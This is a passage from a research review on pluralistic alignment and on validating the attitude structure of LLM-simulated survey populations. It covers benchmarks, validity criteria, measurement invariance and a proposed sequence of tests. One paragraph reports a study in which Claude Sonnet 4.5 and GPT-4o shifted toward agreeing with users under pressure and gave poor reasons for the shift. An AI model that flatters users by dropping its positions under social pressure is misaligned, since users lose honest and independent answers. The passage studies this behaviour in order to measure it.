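Some evaluations do not even use the full marginal distribution. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) counts an answer on GlobalOpinionQA as correct if it matches the country's most common one, so a country that splits 51 to 49 has the same correct answer as one that splits 99 to 1. Others discard structure from the human data. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) tests its theory by drawing each demographic group's answer to each question independently from that group's marginal distribution, which removes any connection between individual members' answers to different questions.

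Tests of Overton pluralism measure whether people would find their own view in a response. One of them, OP-Bench, has 60 questions on which real users have given their opinions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes how the benchmark sorts these users into clusters for each question and uses a judge model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the response represents each user. It averages the ratings within each cluster so that a small cluster's ratings aren't lost among the majority's. Because the clusters are specific to one question, a high score shows that the model covers the views on each issue, but not whether it captures which people hold which views together.

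Combinations can also be tested in open-ended text. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes how Majer and colleagues identified which aspects of a book reviewers mention and how these combine within one review. They compared the models' reviews with an equally sized sample of human reviews, which also provides a human-to-human benchmark.

Matching each country's answers separately can also hide errors in the differences between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models with three prompting methods on two survey subjects. The method that conventional distribution scores favoured most often flattened the differences between countries the most in all eight combinations of model and subject. This is direct evidence that a method can score better question by question while reproducing structure less well, at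 least between groups.

### Naming the group, the use and the level

Recent proposals try to make claims about representation more specific. Wu and Bodhwani want every claim of pluralism to name the people whose judgments define success, such as the adults of one country or an age group within it. Only 29 of the 70 works they reviewed specified both a form of pluralism and a human reference group based on real data. They also propose a minimum standard for reports, which includes how researchers sampled the people and obtained the model's answers. But their formulas treat one question at a time, so a study could meet the standard without testing structure.

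In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) judge synthetic data by its intended use. Filling in a person's missing answer requires *predictive validity*, meaning a match with that person's real answers. Studying how much opinions vary requires *distributional validity*. Analyzing group differences or what predicts an attitude requires *substantive validity*, meaning similar results on real and synthetic data. They refuse to combine the three into one score because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another that the user needs.

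They applied the scheme to a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on artificial intelligence in the 27 countries of the European Union, with 10,935 to 12,583 respondents per analysis. Four language models received detailed profiles and answered the questions that form three indices of attitudes to AI. For comparison, they trained statistical models on the real answers and tested them on people left out of training.

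The best source of data differed by criterion. A random forest's predictions correlated with real people's scores at about 0.5, and the best language model's at no more than 0.40. But the random forest's predictions had only about half the spread of real people's scores, while GPT-4.1 mini's had 79 to 85 per cent. All four language models mostly put age and education groups in the right order, but they exaggerated the differences between education groups in all twelve comparisons, by up to 3.4 times. At least seven of the ten strongest predictors in the real data were also among the ten strongest in each synthetic dataset.

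D'Ecclesiis and colleagues regard these results as cautiously encouraging, and for studies that need only the order of groups, they are. They do not show that the attitudes are correctly related to each other. All the predictors came from the real profiles in the prompt, so the tests measure how each index depends on the profile. Even the spread of an index can be misleading. For an index that averages *k* questions, each with variance *v* and an average correlation *r* between them,

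variance of the index = *v* × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] ÷ *k*.

Five questions with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 give an index with a variance of 0.52, and five questions with a variance of 0.65 and a correlation of 0.75 give the same result. An index can therefore have the right spread even when its questions vary too little and correlate too strongly, because the two errors cancel.

Kutzner and colleagues treat structure as a separate level of validity and tie it to particular uses. Researchers who only want to explore ideas or try out a questionnaire need correct averages, spread and reactions to wording. Those who use a model instead of a human sample to compare groups also need measurement invariance across those groups, correct experimental effects and some human data for calibration. Anyone who predicts behaviour has to test the predictions against what people did.

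This order is sensible but too lenient on exploration, because someone who explores which attitudes might influence others is already relying on structure. In the Lithuanian workplace survey, language models produced significant indirect effects that the human data did not show.

Kutzner and colleagues also predict that structural fidelity will be at most weakly related to success in predicting behaviour. They think a match in how personas react to wording and question order should be more informative. They present no data on this, and they say a contrary result would vindicate structural tests. Artificial Societies, a company that sells synthetic audiences, employs some of the paper's authors and funded the others. The prediction is still reasonable, because what people say and what they do are only moderately related. A model that reproduced every correlation in a questionnaire could fail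 to predict who buys a heat pump, but it would still be the better choice for a study of opinion itself.

### Whether a model should imitate a population

Williams and colleagues regard structure as essential to representing a group. Their case rests partly on how social scientists describe cultures. The main theories of values, such as Schwartz's theory of basic human values, describe which values go together, so a model that gets the separate answers right but not how they relate has missed what these theories describe. Their case also rests on fairness, because a model that connects opinions too strongly leaves out people who disagree with their own side, and these people are often already poorly represented in politics. Kutzner and colleagues similarly count the loss of variety within a group as a failure to recognise its members.

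The opposing view is that averages are enough for many uses. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a Californian voter who wants to know how a ballot measure will fare. Jo fine-tuned a small model on answers to American opinion polls, which reduced its average error on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. If such fine-tuning works for ballot measures, the voter doesn't need to know how support for the measure correlates with anything else.

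In this example, the result of the ballot measure depends on who votes. If half of all adults support it and half of all adults turn out, support among voters could in theory be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so forecasting the result requires the joint distribution of support and turnout. Averages are enough for estimating the total for one question in a fixed population, which covers much ordinary polling, but not when the answer to a second question, such as whether someone will vote, determines whose opinion counts.

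How much averages leave out can also depend on a moral choice. Sorensen and colleagues describe benchmarks that model a jury of individual people. Each juror *i* gives a response a score *u*ᵢ, and a formula combines the scores:

*w* = (average of *u*ᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, *w* is the plain average. As α increases, jurors with low scores count for more, until only the worst-off juror matters. Suppose a juror's score is the number of adopted policies they back, and the government adopts both the carbon tax and nuclear power. The average score is 1 whether the two policies have the same supporters or opposite ones. But when α is 0.5, *w* is 0.5 with the same supporters and 1 with opposite supporters, and for very large α the values are 0 and 1. Structure therefore matters here to anyone who cares about how evenly the benefits are spread as well as the average.

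A more basic objection is that a system can serve people without imitating them. Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation in answers is undesirable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled, as in customer support. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) goes further and treats pluralism as mainly a matter of how a system handles disagreement in conversation. If an assistant agreed with every user, its answers taken together would match the distribution of opinion perfectly, but no user would hear a different view from it.

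Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a score that separates changes of position made for good reasons from those made under pressure. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both shifted towards agreement with the user and scored poorly on the quality of their reasons. Both models are now old, but the distinction does not depend on them. It also applies to tests of structure, because an assistant that agreed with every user on every issue would reproduce all the correlations between their opinions.

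*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) favours another alternative to imitation, in which many AI systems operate under different authorities instead of a single system representing everyone. Different communities could then set their own rules, and no developer would need to imitate the whole population accurately.

These objections succeed against population matching as a general goal for assistants, but structural tests are still relevant to developing assistants. A developer who tests an assistant on simulated users needs those users to have realistic combinations of views, or the test will miss the people whom the assistant serves badly. An assistant that infers a user's opinions from a few facts also depends on correct covariance. In both cases, the model of the users must be structurally accurate, but the assistant itself can behave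 quite differently from them.

Another worry is that a faithful copy of human attitudes would include human prejudice. Sorensen and colleagues note that a model that matches a population will express harmful opinions as often as its members hold them. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes the opinions that surveys record, so copying them may reproduce existing exclusions while appearing neutral. It also questions whether there is an obvious population to copy, since global users, local communities and marginalised groups would all give different answers.

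Wu and Bodhwani give the best reply: they separate describing what people believe from deciding how a system should act. A researcher testing a campaign against discrimination needs a simulated public that includes prejudiced people, but there is no reason for a public assistant to express prejudiced views in proportion to how many people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting a model's answers to a range of reasonable ones, which suits an assistant. In a simulation, the same limit would change the marginal distributions and probably the correlations.

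A simulation that gets the structure of attitudes wrong can also attribute prejudice to people who do not have it. For example, one decision model far underestimated how many American men with traditional values think men and women have similar abilities at work.

Finally, demographic groups may be the wrong unit. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate responses from a language model. Average ratings differed between groups. Men, for example, rated the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. But agreement within groups was low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups tested: women, men, liberals, conservatives, and White and Black raters. Some of this disagreement is probably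 careless rating, since each person rated only five responses and nobody rated the same one twice. Even so, attributing a single view to women or to conservatives would misrepresent many of them.

The low agreement is a good reason to measure covariance within groups, but researchers should still report results by group. If a synthetic sample is accurate for young people and wrong for old people, a decision based on it can harm old people, whether or not they agree with each other. Researchers can also define groups by values or past opinions and test invariance in the same way, but they should form these groups using questions that are not part of the test. People grouped because they gave the same answers to a set of questions will differ little on those questions, leaving hardly any covariance to compare.

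### A test sequence

The intended use decides which comparisons have to succeed.

| Use | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the total for one question | The marginal distribution in the right population |
| Comparing the average attitudes of groups | Loadings, intercepts and factor means in each group |
| Counting people who combine two views | The joint distribution of the two answers |
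| Studying how attitudes are related | Loadings, factor variances and factor covariances |
| Inferring a user's other opinions | Covariance within groups, and predictions for real individuals |
| Showing a user the range of views | Coverage of the views people hold, with no invented ones |

For each use of a simulated population, researchers can work through the following steps and stop once they have tested everything that use requires.

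1. *Choose the population and the use.* Name the country, the year and the groups, and decide how large an error would be acceptable before looking at any synthetic data. Include the groups that a wrong decision would affect most. A group with only thirty human respondents cannot support a firm conclusion in either direction.

2. *Check the human measurement model in each group.* Fit the factor model to the human answers first, and record any DIF between human groups for comparison with the personas. If the model does not fit the human data at all, compare the correlations between single questions instead of factors.

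3. *Fix the prompt procedure.* Generate one respondent per request, and let the model see its earlier answers if the test concerns covariance within a profile. Put a second version, with equivalent wording and another question order, through the same tests.

4. *Compare marginal distributions by group.* Report a distance and also any answers that the model never gives. Wu and Bodhwani offer the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three options, while a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. Only a tenth of the answers would have to move, but the opinion of one person in ten has vanished.

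5. *Compare covariance within groups.* Report variances, the pattern of the correlations and their strength separately. Have the same personas answer twice, so that random variation cannot pass for the human variety of opinion.

6. *Test measurement invariance between people and personas.* Go from the configural to the strict step within each group that is large enough, and count questions with constant answers as failures.

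7. *Compare factor means, variances and covariances.* Invariance does not guarantee any of these.

8. *Test single questions for DIF.* Include the interaction between persona and group. The result also shows which questions to leave out if the rest of the scale works.

9. *Add a human-to-human benchmark and a statistical baseline.* Put both through the same comparisons as the personas. The baseline depends on the available data. With complete answers from other people, it can be a Gaussian copula. With only published totals, it can be random answers drawn from those totals.

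A single ratio then places the personas between the two:

remaining gap = (error of personas − error of second human sample) ÷ (error of baseline − error of second human sample).

A remaining gap of 0 means the personas are as close to the target as other people are, and a gap of 1 means they are no better than the baseline. In the American study of newspaper opinion pieces, the remaining gap in correlation error, with random answers as the baseline, is (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ (2.58 − 1.10), or 0.74, for Qwen's personas and 1.57 for Gemma's.
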